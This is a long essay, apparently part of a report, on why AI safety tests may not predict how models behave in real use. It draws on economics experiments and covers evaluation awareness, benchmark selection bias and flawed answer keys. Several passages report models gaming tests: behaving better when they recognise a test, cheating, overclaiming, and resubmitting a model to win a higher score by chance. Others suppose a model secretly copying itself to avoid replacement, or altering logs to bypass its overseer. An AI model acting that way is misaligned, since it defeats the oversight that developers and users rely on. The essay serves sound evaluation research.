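Economists have also varied scrutiny within the laboratory. In 1994 Hoffman and colleagues compared ordinary dictator games with a version in which even the experimenter couldn't tell what each person gave. In the ordinary games, 22 of 48 people (46 per cent) gave away at least $3 of their $10, compared with 12 of 77 (16 per cent) in the fully anonymous version.

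Later researchers, including Bolton, Zwick and Katok in 1998, collected data that cast doubt on this result. George Loewenstein also argued in 1999 that an experimenter who goes to great lengths to guarantee secrecy may suggest to participants that they are supposed to act selfishly. The lower gifts could then be another response to the experimenter's apparent wishes.

Researchers can hide individual choices by adding chance to the answers. List and colleagues told people to answer "no" if they had given nothing to a common fund or if their mother was born in the first half of the year. If 60 per cent gave and half of all mothers were born in the first half of the year, about 30 per cent answer "yes". The researcher doubles that figure to estimate the share who gave. A "no" reveals little about the person who says it. More people gave when their decisions were less anonymous.

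Much weaker hints of an audience can matter too. Haley and Fessler found that 55 per cent of dictators gave something in an ordinary dictator game, and 88 per cent did when the computer screen showed a pair of eyes. Outside the laboratory, Bandiera and colleagues studied a British fruit farm where one worker's extra effort lowered the pay of the others. Workers took this into account only when their colleagues could see how much they picked. The exact effect of anonymity in dictator games is uncertain, but people respond to whether they think anyone is watching.

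### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models, and asked up to five questions about whether each transcript was a test. A transcript's score is the share of answers that call it a test. These scores are summarised as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

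The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored highest in its family, and scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Anthropic's lowest score came from a small model and its highest from a large one, so size may explain part of that rise. In 2025 Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, but they used different transcripts, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend.

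Whether a model says it is being tested depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind certain coding and office tasks from benchmarks, it almost always said the motive was practical. When they asked where the same tasks came from, it usually said they came from a test. Asking also shows only what a model can recognise when prompted to consider whether it is in a test, and only if it answers honestly.

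Other researchers look at what models write unprompted, or at what goes on inside them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did both with six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an evaluator, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two. At the best layer, this average difference separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did. The signal may partly reflect other differences between chat and test questions, such as style. Still, a researcher who only reads a model's output could miss awareness that affects its behaviour.

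Developers report the same problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model in June 2026, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. Also in June, Neo Research found that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise tests too, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their awareness had been near zero a few months earlier.

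During automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. But the system card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises this gap.

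### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can measure how a model's beliefs about its situation affect its behaviour by changing those beliefs and keeping the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. They first compared tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests, which is the opposite of what the card dealers did.

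Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference on its own. But when they also told a model what the test measured, its success rate rose or fell substantially, depending on whether the description was correct. The models whose behaviour differed most between tests and real use were also those that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

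*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in the other direction, from a small experiment on Anthropic's models. The task offered an easy way to cheat, and was given with and without a sentence stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1.

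These two findings are compatible because the added sentence told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark was about behaviour, which nearly states the test's purpose. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. On a wider set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming test, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5. Its low cheating rate on the wider set of tasks would therefore have been a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

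### Why a weak stand-in can mislead

Suppose a model believes it is in a test with probability *p* when it really is, and with probability *q* when it is in real use. It misbehaves at rate *b*<sub>T</sub> when it believes it is in a test and at rate *b*<sub>U</sub> when it doesn't. The difference between its misbehaviour in tests and in use is then

$$(p - q)(b_T - b_U)$$

The first factor is how well the model can tell tests from real use, and the second is how much its behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested. If either is zero, the model's behaviour in tests matches its behaviour in use. In the invented example below, both models misbehave 2 per cent of the time when they believe they are in a test and 30 per cent of the time otherwise.

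| Model | Takes a test for a test | Takes real use for a test | Misbehaves in tests | Misbehaves in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Strong | 90% | 10% | 4.8% | 27.2% |

A researcher who studied only the weak model would find that tests predict real use perfectly. But the strong model misbehaves less than a third as often as the weak one in the same test, and far more often in real use. The two models have the same motives, and their behaviour differs only because the strong one is better at recognising tests.

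The second factor can grow too. Both Fable models received the same statement that the task was part of a benchmark, so Fable 5.1 shouldn't have had trouble recognising the test. Recognising a test may have changed its behaviour less than it changed Fable 5.2's, or Fable 5.1 may have identified the task as a test even without the statement. Whatever the reason, an experiment on Fable 5.1 would have given false reassurance about Fable 5.2. Four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice reported that models often keep cheating even when a task is obviously a test.

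Oversight experiments may be especially easy to recognise, because many use questions from public datasets. Li and colleagues found that three leading models classified transcripts from a group of common benchmarks as tests more than 83 per cent of the time. A debater that recognises such a question could argue honestly because it expects someone to check the answer. Nobody has shown that this has affected the results of debate experiments, and a debater trained to win might ignore a possible check. But if a debater that can't recognise the experiment behaves the same way in tests and in use, that is little evidence that one that can recognise it will too.

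### When a model takes real use for a test

Models also often misclassify real use as a test, at least when asked. Li and colleagues asked six models two questions about transcripts of real coding sessions, and about half of the answers classified the sessions as tests. This figure may be too high, because asking about tests can itself make a model more likely to classify a session as one.

A model that mistakes real use for a test might behave well because it expects to be graded. It might also do harm because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a further risk, that the model could guess wrongly at the purpose of the supposed test and act on that guess. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should act "as if the consequences may be real".

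Keeping a system permanently unsure whether it is being tested would make *p* and *q* equal in the formula, so its behaviour in tests would predict its behaviour in use. But this may be hardest to do where the stakes are highest. Testers can't safely give a system real control over a company's money or computers, so a system that has such control has good evidence that the situation is real.

### Asking a model what it would do

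Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. Agents are models connected to software that feeds them information and carries out their instructions. Their behaviour can differ from the answers even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

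In one of their examples, a model learns that its developer will replace it tomorrow. A questionnaire states this in a few sentences, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in that position would learn of its replacement from one cheerful email in a stream of lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would tell it that the email matters or that it could copy itself.

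Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between the two cases.

- An agent receives far more information, most of it irrelevant to the decision.
- It builds its own course of action from small steps, many of them harmless taken one at a time, where a questionnaire usually offers a short list.
- It acts repeatedly and responds to what happens.
- Its software may give it a memory and prompt it to plan, which changes how it reaches a decision.

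Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out when working as agents. In another experiment, standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent. Some of their other evidence is less direct. For example, tools and planning software make models much better at arithmetic puzzles and programming, but this doesn't show that they change a model's willingness to do harm. They regard the question as open and the evidence as preliminary. The experiments on agents were also tests, so they show only that models' answers differed from their actions in a test, and actions in use may differ from both.

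The card dealers' promises were a poor guide to the cards they sold. Similarly, in oversight research, asking a model whether it would mislead a judge can't replace observing how it argues before one.

### Studying real use

Natural field experiments avoid the effects of scrutiny because participants don't know they are being studied. AI developers can likewise study what a model does for its users. Hsu and Arnesen found the gap between tests and use this way, and OpenAI has started to track that gap.

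Unlike a dealer at a card show, who had no reason to suspect an experiment, a model may suspect one during ordinary work. Data from real use therefore show how the model behaves with whatever suspicions it has there. Developers need to know this about that use, but the data don't show how the model would behave if it were sure nobody was watching.

The situations that matter most are also rare in ordinary use. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, a sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no case, but a billion conversations would contain about a thousand. And unless someone can grade a superhuman system's work as the grading company graded List's cards, researchers studying real use could see what the system did but not tell whether it was good.

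Researchers could add temptations to an AI system's real work, as List's buyers did with dealers, but this would put users at risk. List defends natural field experiments by arguing that organisations already impose untested policies on millions of people, and that testing those policies first is more ethical. This argument is stronger for a new price or a reminder letter than for an experiment that invites an AI agent to damage someone's files.

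Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a safer method in 2025. They take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply and have another model write a new one, which no user receives. But the earlier replies still have the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages and found that which model wrote the original replies still affected whether judges thought the conversation was a test. The method is harder to use with agents, because someone has to simulate the consequences of each new action.

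### More realistic tests

Making an AI test look more like real use is like taking an economics experiment out of the classroom, and List's study gives a reason not to expect too much from it. When he replaced abstract quality with a named card, the share of pairs who settled on the most selfish outcome rose only from 33 to 41 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Dealers still showed some generosity when they sold real cards face to face, and their behaviour changed much more when they didn't know they were in an experiment.

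Making a test realistic helps to the extent that it stops an AI model recognising it as a test, and the same test may convince one model but not another. On tasks modelled on professional work, GPT-5.4 more often judged whether it was being tested from the task itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of a test as decisive. If designers tune a test until an older model mistakes it for real use, it may still fail to convince a newer one.

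Developers could also keep descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods out of models' training text, as *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes. The proposal rests largely on intuition so far, though experiments are under way. A capable model might still infer from the situation itself that it is being tested.

### Varying the apparent scrutiny

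Researchers can instead accept that a model may recognise the test and measure how much this changes its behaviour. They run the same task with different levels of apparent scrutiny and compare the results, as Hoffman and colleagues did. If behaviour stays the same across a wide range of levels, there is less reason to worry about whether the model believes it is being tested. The experiments on the Fable models and on OpenAI's agents both used this method.

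However, telling a model that nobody is watching may make it more suspicious, much as Hoffman's participants may have guessed from the elaborate secrecy what the experimenters expected. Hsu and Arnesen found that the effect of such statements depends on what the model thinks the test is for, so a comparison that only adds the word "test" can miss a large effect.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can change that activity directly. When Heidari and colleagues pushed it towards the pattern associated with tests, models mentioned tests more often. Pushing it the other way didn't consistently reduce these mentions, mainly because they were already rare. Strong interventions also damaged the models, and one model sometimes returned empty responses. Researchers therefore can't rule out damage as the cause of a change in behaviour unless they check that the model can still do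 its ordinary work.

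## How does the choice of tasks, models and methods bias the result?

Researchers' choice of tasks, models and methods can make an experiment misleading, even if a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Researchers need tasks they can score and models on which a method has a chance of working, and they tend to report the methods that did best. If these choices favour cases where oversight works, the results will overstate how well it works elsewhere. Economists have measured similar biases by comparing the cases that researchers studied first, or published, with the rest.

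### Early adopters

The American company Opower sends households letters that compare their energy use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggest ways to save. Electricity companies that buy the service almost always send no letters to a random group of customers, which makes the effect easy to measure. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households.

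In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7 per cent. The trials covered 508,000 households in different parts of the country, so they looked like a good basis for prediction. Allcott used them to predict the average effect in the next 101 trials, adjusting for differences between households such as electric heating. The prediction was about 1.7 or 1.9 per cent, depending on the method of adjustment, but the actual average was 1.26 per cent. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

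Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many companies also began with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to cut, and added others later. Investor-owned companies tended to wait, and the letters had less effect on their customers. Allcott calls this site selection bias, which occurs when the places that adopt or evaluate a programme are also places where it works unusually well or badly. This can happen without dishonesty, since it is sensible to start with the most responsive customers when a company can't reach everyone at once.

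Repeating the trial ten times didn't remove the bias, because all ten sites were early adopters. Similarly, ten more debate experiments on stories from QuALITY would measure more precisely how well debate works on such stories, but would not show whether it works less well on other material.

### Published and unpublished trials

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that doesn't much change people's options or financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 government trials covered 23 million people. On average, the published nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, and the government nudges raised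 it by 1.4 points.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of this difference, or roughly five percentage points, to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person. The split depends on the statistical model. An earlier version of the paper (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) concluded that selective publication could account for the whole difference.

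When samples are small, only exaggerated results can reach statistical significance. The typical published trial had 484 people in each treatment group and an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. This implies a standard error of about 6.3/2.8 = 2.25 points, so a result had to reach about 1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, any significant benefit measured in such a trial is at least three times the true effect. The typical government trial had about 10,000 people in each treatment group and could detect an effect of 0.8 points.

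If researchers write up only their significant results, the published average will be too high even if they report each trial accurately. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, perhaps because many forecasters knew the published studies. People who worked professionally with nudges predicted 1.95 points.

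Oversight researchers have also published discouraging results, such as cases in which debate made weak judges less accurate. But the nudge units recorded every trial from the start. There is no similar record of oversight experiments, so we can't calculate how much the published ones overstate the benefits.

### Volunteers

Most programmes that help households save energy require people to sign up. *Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* points out that this makes some selection bias unavoidable, because people who join differ from those who don't. Suppose people who apply for an insulation rebate would have cut their energy use by 3 per cent anyway, and the rebate adds another 2. Comparing them with people who didn't apply, and whose energy use stayed the same, would credit the rebate with 5 per cent. Giving the rebate to a random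 half of the applicants and comparing the two halves would yield the true figure of 2, but only for people who apply.

Opower's trials largely avoid this problem because households receive the letters unless they cancel them, and only about 0.6 per cent cancel in the first year.

Selecting which institutions join a trial can even change which option looks better. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials found that the operation worked fairly well, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients there.

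The judges in oversight experiments are volunteers, and people who agree to read long debates about fusion reactors may be more patient than staff who would have to do so every day. The debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues came mostly from a university debate team. A method that works with skilled and willing people could do harm when less skilled or less willing people use it.

### Questions with answer keys

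Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers. Debate experiments also use the answer key to assign one debater the correct answer to defend and the other a wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well in such experiments may work only in fields where correct answers are available.

If a question has a reliable answer key, somebody has already settled it, so there is probably an argument or piece of evidence that a person can follow, and debate needs one. On a question that nobody can settle, the honest debater may have no such argument to give. Choosing questions with answer keys would then favour debate, just as the choice of early sites favoured Opower's letters.

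Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *TheoPhysEval* how strongly the need for an answer key restricts the choice of tasks, even among very hard ones. They asked experts in theoretical physics for unpublished problems related to current research, each with a known answer that was hard to guess and easy to verify. They left out important open problems and advised contributors to publish any solutions to those instead. Each of the 50 problems would typically take a world expert about a day or less to solve.

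OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the benchmark's problems. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists must build a theory, then choose a good question to ask of it, before they reach a calculation with a checkable answer. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about those earlier stages, where an overseer would have no answer key.

The results also cast doubt on answer keys written by experts. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had made mistakes on several other problems. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case.

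Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the answer key, most disagreements between them come from errors in the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 40 questions out of 1,000 and the model is wrong on 20 others. The model disagrees with the key on 60 questions and is right on 40 of them. It scores 94 per cent, although its true accuracy is 98 per cent. A perfect model would score only 96 per cent, and a judge who followed its advice would be marked wrong on the 40 questions where the key is wrong.

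The physicists were able to correct their solutions because they could redo the calculations. But researchers who check only the answers on which the expert and the model disagree will miss any mistake that both make. Some contributors to TheoPhysEval had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. In sandwiching, experts are supposed to make the final decision on whether non-experts succeeded. If an expert changes the answer key because a model's argument seems convincing, but can't check the argument independently, the key depends on the same kind of judgement that the experiment is meant to test.

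Other physics benchmarks had more serious faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review answers that graders had marked wrong (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). The model was at fault in only four of the 152 cases they reviewed from three benchmarks drawn from public sources. The rest involved a wrong reference solution, an unclear question or a grader that didn't recognise a correct answer in another form. After the review, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent.

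That increase is partly due to the removal of questions, since the first score covers 202 questions and the second covers 116. If the model had failed all 86 of the removed questions, dropping them would have raised its score to about 82 per cent without regrading any answers. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but Ansari and colleagues chose which cases to review from questions that the model had repeatedly failed. Such a review finds errors that lowered the model's score but misses those that raised it.

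### How hard questions collect wrong answers

When models get too good for a benchmark, researchers often keep only the questions that models still get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how this affects the share of wrong answers in the answer key, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Other researchers had already rechecked the original labels and found that 11.1 per cent were wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs where all 66 models in Guo's main group disagreed with the original label, 61 per cent of those labels were wrong.

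If *π* is the share of wrong labels at the start, *c* the share of wrongly labelled items that pass the filter, and *f* the share of all items that pass, the share of wrong labels afterwards is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here *f* was 3.8 per cent and *c* was about 21 per cent, which gives 0.111 × 0.21/0.038, or about 0.61. Fewer than 2 per cent of the correctly labelled photographs passed, so a wrongly labelled one was more than ten times as likely to pass. A model that correctly names what is in a photograph still counts as failing if the label is wrong.

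An oversight experiment could have the same problem if researchers kept only the questions that a weak judge gets wrong, to create a clear gap between judge and debaters. Wherever the answer key was wrong, they would tell the "honest" debater to defend a false answer and would count it as an error when the judge rejected that answer. This would make a good oversight method look worse than it is. Errors in answer keys can therefore bias results in either direction, and we can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

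Guo suggests that researchers who build such benchmarks first apply their filter to items with corrected labels and report the error rate among the items that pass. Chandra and colleagues instead avoided the issue by keeping problems that AI systems could solve.

### Choosing models that suit the method

In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers usually pick a weak supervisor that does better than chance and a student that could do much better than the supervisor. This wide gap is useful because it makes the performance gap recovered (PGR) less sensitive to errors in the student's score. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the student's ceiling is 62, a one-point error changes the PGR by 0.5, compared with 0.05 if the ceiling is 80.

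If a supervisor is right less often than chance, a student could do worse than its supervisor instead of better. For example, a student might learn from 101 labels on very similar yes-or-no questions and adopt the majority view. If each label is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, so the student improves on its supervisor. If each label is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and the student does much worse than its supervisor. People can fall below chance when a question has a tempting wrong answer, and they may do so more often on questions that are far beyond them. Experiments that use only supervisors above chance don't test this case.

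Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a similar rule to choose models with faults to repair. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on tests of a fault such as deception, with 1 as perfect behaviour, and considered it only if every score was between 0.05 and 0.9. A model scoring lower might lack the ability to behave well, and one scoring higher had too little left to improve. They then chose the qualifying model with the most room for improvement.

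Excluding models that already score almost 1 makes progress easier to detect, but it limits the study to common faults. A model that deceives its users once in 10,000 conversations would be excluded, although it could be dangerous if millions of people relied on it. A method's success at reducing common faults is weak evidence that it would remove rare ones.

### The best of a hundred methods

Researchers who try many methods and report the best will overstate its quality, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Suppose that 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.50, and that random error in measuring each one follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single method has only a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring above 0.70. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

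$$1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 0.90$$

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best method will score about 0.75. If the researchers measured it again on new questions, they should expect a score of 0.50, which is 0.25 lower.

| Equally good methods tried | Average overstatement of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
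| 1,000 | 0.32 |

In practice some methods are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*<sub>T</sub>, and the measurement error has standard deviation *σ*<sub>E</sub>, the share of the lead that should survive a new measurement is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

When the methods' true quality and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 methods appears to be about 0.35 better than average, and half of that lead is real. Larger tests reduce the standard deviation of the error, *σ*<sub>E</sub>, so a larger share of the lead is real. AI agents make the problem more pressing because they can try hundreds of methods in the time a person needs for a few.

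### Training against public benchmarks

After its automated search for weak-to-strong methods, Anthropic had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and helping with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). Chen and colleagues reported the work in August 2026. Most of it used small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

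For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, a monitoring model checked its code, and the agent then trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed on each of three to five public benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, which penalised methods that neglected any benchmark. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would give a score of 30 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50.

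Anthropic reports that the share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, so if the small model started halfway to a perfect score, a rough calculation suggests that luck could add up to nine points to the top score among 150 equally good methods. This would matter little for deception, where the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap, but more for sycophancy.

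Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported result, though one reached the top three.

Selection also makes the agents' advantage over people look much larger when the best of their many attempts is compared with the average human idea. Anthropic asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which they could not revise after seeing results. On deception, the average human idea closed 20 per cent of the gap, while the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

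Several results suggest that the improvements did not come only from luck or from fitting particular benchmarks. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also tested selected methods with Petri, which they had not used to choose those methods. In Petri, one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge grades the replies. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents trained against only one benchmark.

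Some of the unseen benchmarks were close to the originals. The one for power seeking used other games from the same collection, and the one for privacy used another part of the same dataset. Petri was more independent, but it used a Claude model both to hold the conversations and to grade them. The audit could therefore miss problems that both that model and the agents fail to recognize.

The agents also had to avoid damaging the models' other abilities, but the check for this could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every reported method passed the check.

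In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. Opus 4.8 was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, at 158 against 156 on an index of general capability, so the result provides little evidence about larger gaps in capability.

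The study is good evidence that AI agents can reduce known, common faults when they have a reasonable way to measure them. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks exist for them, and they contrast this work with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. The study therefore can't show that agents would make progress on a fault that no benchmark detects.

### Held-out tasks, registration and random choice

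Testing the winning method on new tasks removes most of the advantage it gained from luck, provided that researchers don't use those tasks to choose again. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used the public benchmarks to rank methods, the unseen benchmark to pick among the leaders, and Petri for the final check. But new tasks don't remove a bias that they share with the original ones. If both sets contain only questions that people have settled, a method can pass both and still fail on questions that people haven't settled.

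Advance registration means recording an experiment's plan before seeing the results. This makes it harder to hide failures or invent explanations afterwards. Each of Anthropic's agents had to write a short paper describing its method before the test, and could not change it later. For an oversight experiment, researchers would register the questions, the judges, the instructions to the debaters and the number of versions they planned to try, and then report all of them.

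Economists and psychologists began registering study designs in advance after many published results failed to replicate. According to List, fewer than 40 per cent of psychology experiments in one large project produced significant results when other researchers repeated them, compared with about two-thirds in experimental economics. He adds that some of these failures may reflect differences in people or design rather than false results. In another project, researchers used many different designs to study how competition affects moral behaviour, and the true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the usual sampling error. Registering a single design in advance wouldn't have revealed this variation.

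Choosing tasks at random deals with selection bias more directly, because whether a task enters the experiment no longer depends on how well the method works on it. Researchers would list the tasks they care about, such as every code change that an AI system submits in a month, and draw some at random. This can be hard to do. According to Allcott, the evaluators of an American job-training programme had hoped to choose their sites at random within 20 groups, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached agreed to take part.

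Some tasks will have no answer key. Suppose that researchers draw 100 tasks and experts can establish the right answer for 70. If the overseer judged 63 of those correctly, its accuracy on them was 90 per cent. Its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 63 to 93 per cent, depending on the other 30. The researchers could narrow this range by choosing ten of the 30 at random and paying for much more expensive checks, such as a machine-checked proof or months of work by several experts. If the overseer was right on five of the ten, the best estimate for all 100 tasks would be 78 per cent. But if some of the ten can't be settled however much the researchers spend, the result will still be a range, though a narrower one.

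## How can a stand-in be checked against a system that does not exist yet?

Researchers can randomly sample a system's tasks only once it is in use. No superhuman system exists yet, so they have to judge whether a stand-in resembles one without observing one. Toxicologists and economists have long faced a milder version of this problem, in which the target exists but they can't experiment on it.

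### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists test a chemical on rats because they may not test it on people. To know that the rat is a good model, they need to know that the chemical works in much the same way in people, but if they already knew that, they wouldn't need the rat. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Its best-known statement is in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

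One way to avoid the circle is to assume that results carry over unless someone knows of a reason they shouldn't. Steel calls this simple induction and rejects it, because the less researchers know about a target, the fewer reasons for doubt they will have. A superhuman system is the extreme case, because nobody has been able to observe one and compare it with today's models.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the model. They then compare the model and the target only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. The best step to compare is a late one that every path from cause to effect passes through, because any important earlier difference should show up there.

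One example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them have more liver cancer, but Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rats, the remaining poison attached to DNA and produced a particular mutation, which also appeared in human cells in a dish. Rats were therefore the better guide to the effect on people, and researchers had learned this without giving anyone aflatoxin.

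### Tracing the human half

Researchers can already study the human part of overseeing superhuman AI: how people read a long argument, whether they test an objection before accepting it, and which kinds of flaw they miss. If a weak model used as a judge misses different flaws than people do, it has failed as a stand-in for them in this respect.

Human judgement also looks like the late step that Steel recommends comparing, because a system has to win approval through what the overseer sees unless it can bypass the overseer. A superhuman system might do that, for example by altering the logs of its own work or the software that records ratings. Experiments on weak systems that can't do this would mislead, even if the judges in them closely resembled people.

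Khosrowi identifies a more general limit, which arises in predictive extrapolation, when neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. The aflatoxin case was what Khosrowi calls attributive extrapolation, because people had already been exposed and fallen ill, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the illness. For an example of the predictive kind, suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people use them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever owned a net, no statistics from that region can show what people there would do with one.

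Khosrowi suggests collecting other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use the nets. For oversight researchers, a good equivalent of the mosquito test is to plant known flaws in work beyond the overseers' own ability and count how many they find. Asking the residents has no good equivalent, because the superhuman system doesn't exist yet and today's models don't reliably predict even their own future behavior.

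### Argument from analogy

*Experimental Localism and External Validity* (Guala, 2003) examines a kind of analogy common in medicine. If people and laboratory animals have the same disease, and a virus causes it in the animals, the virus probably causes it in people too. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so Guala argues that a likeness supports this inference only if it would be very improbable without the same cause at work in both. In his example, the winner's curse, oil companies earned poor returns on their leases and laboratory bidders lost money under the same auction rules. This match is informative because researchers had copied the rules and the uncertainty about value, which left fewer other explanations.

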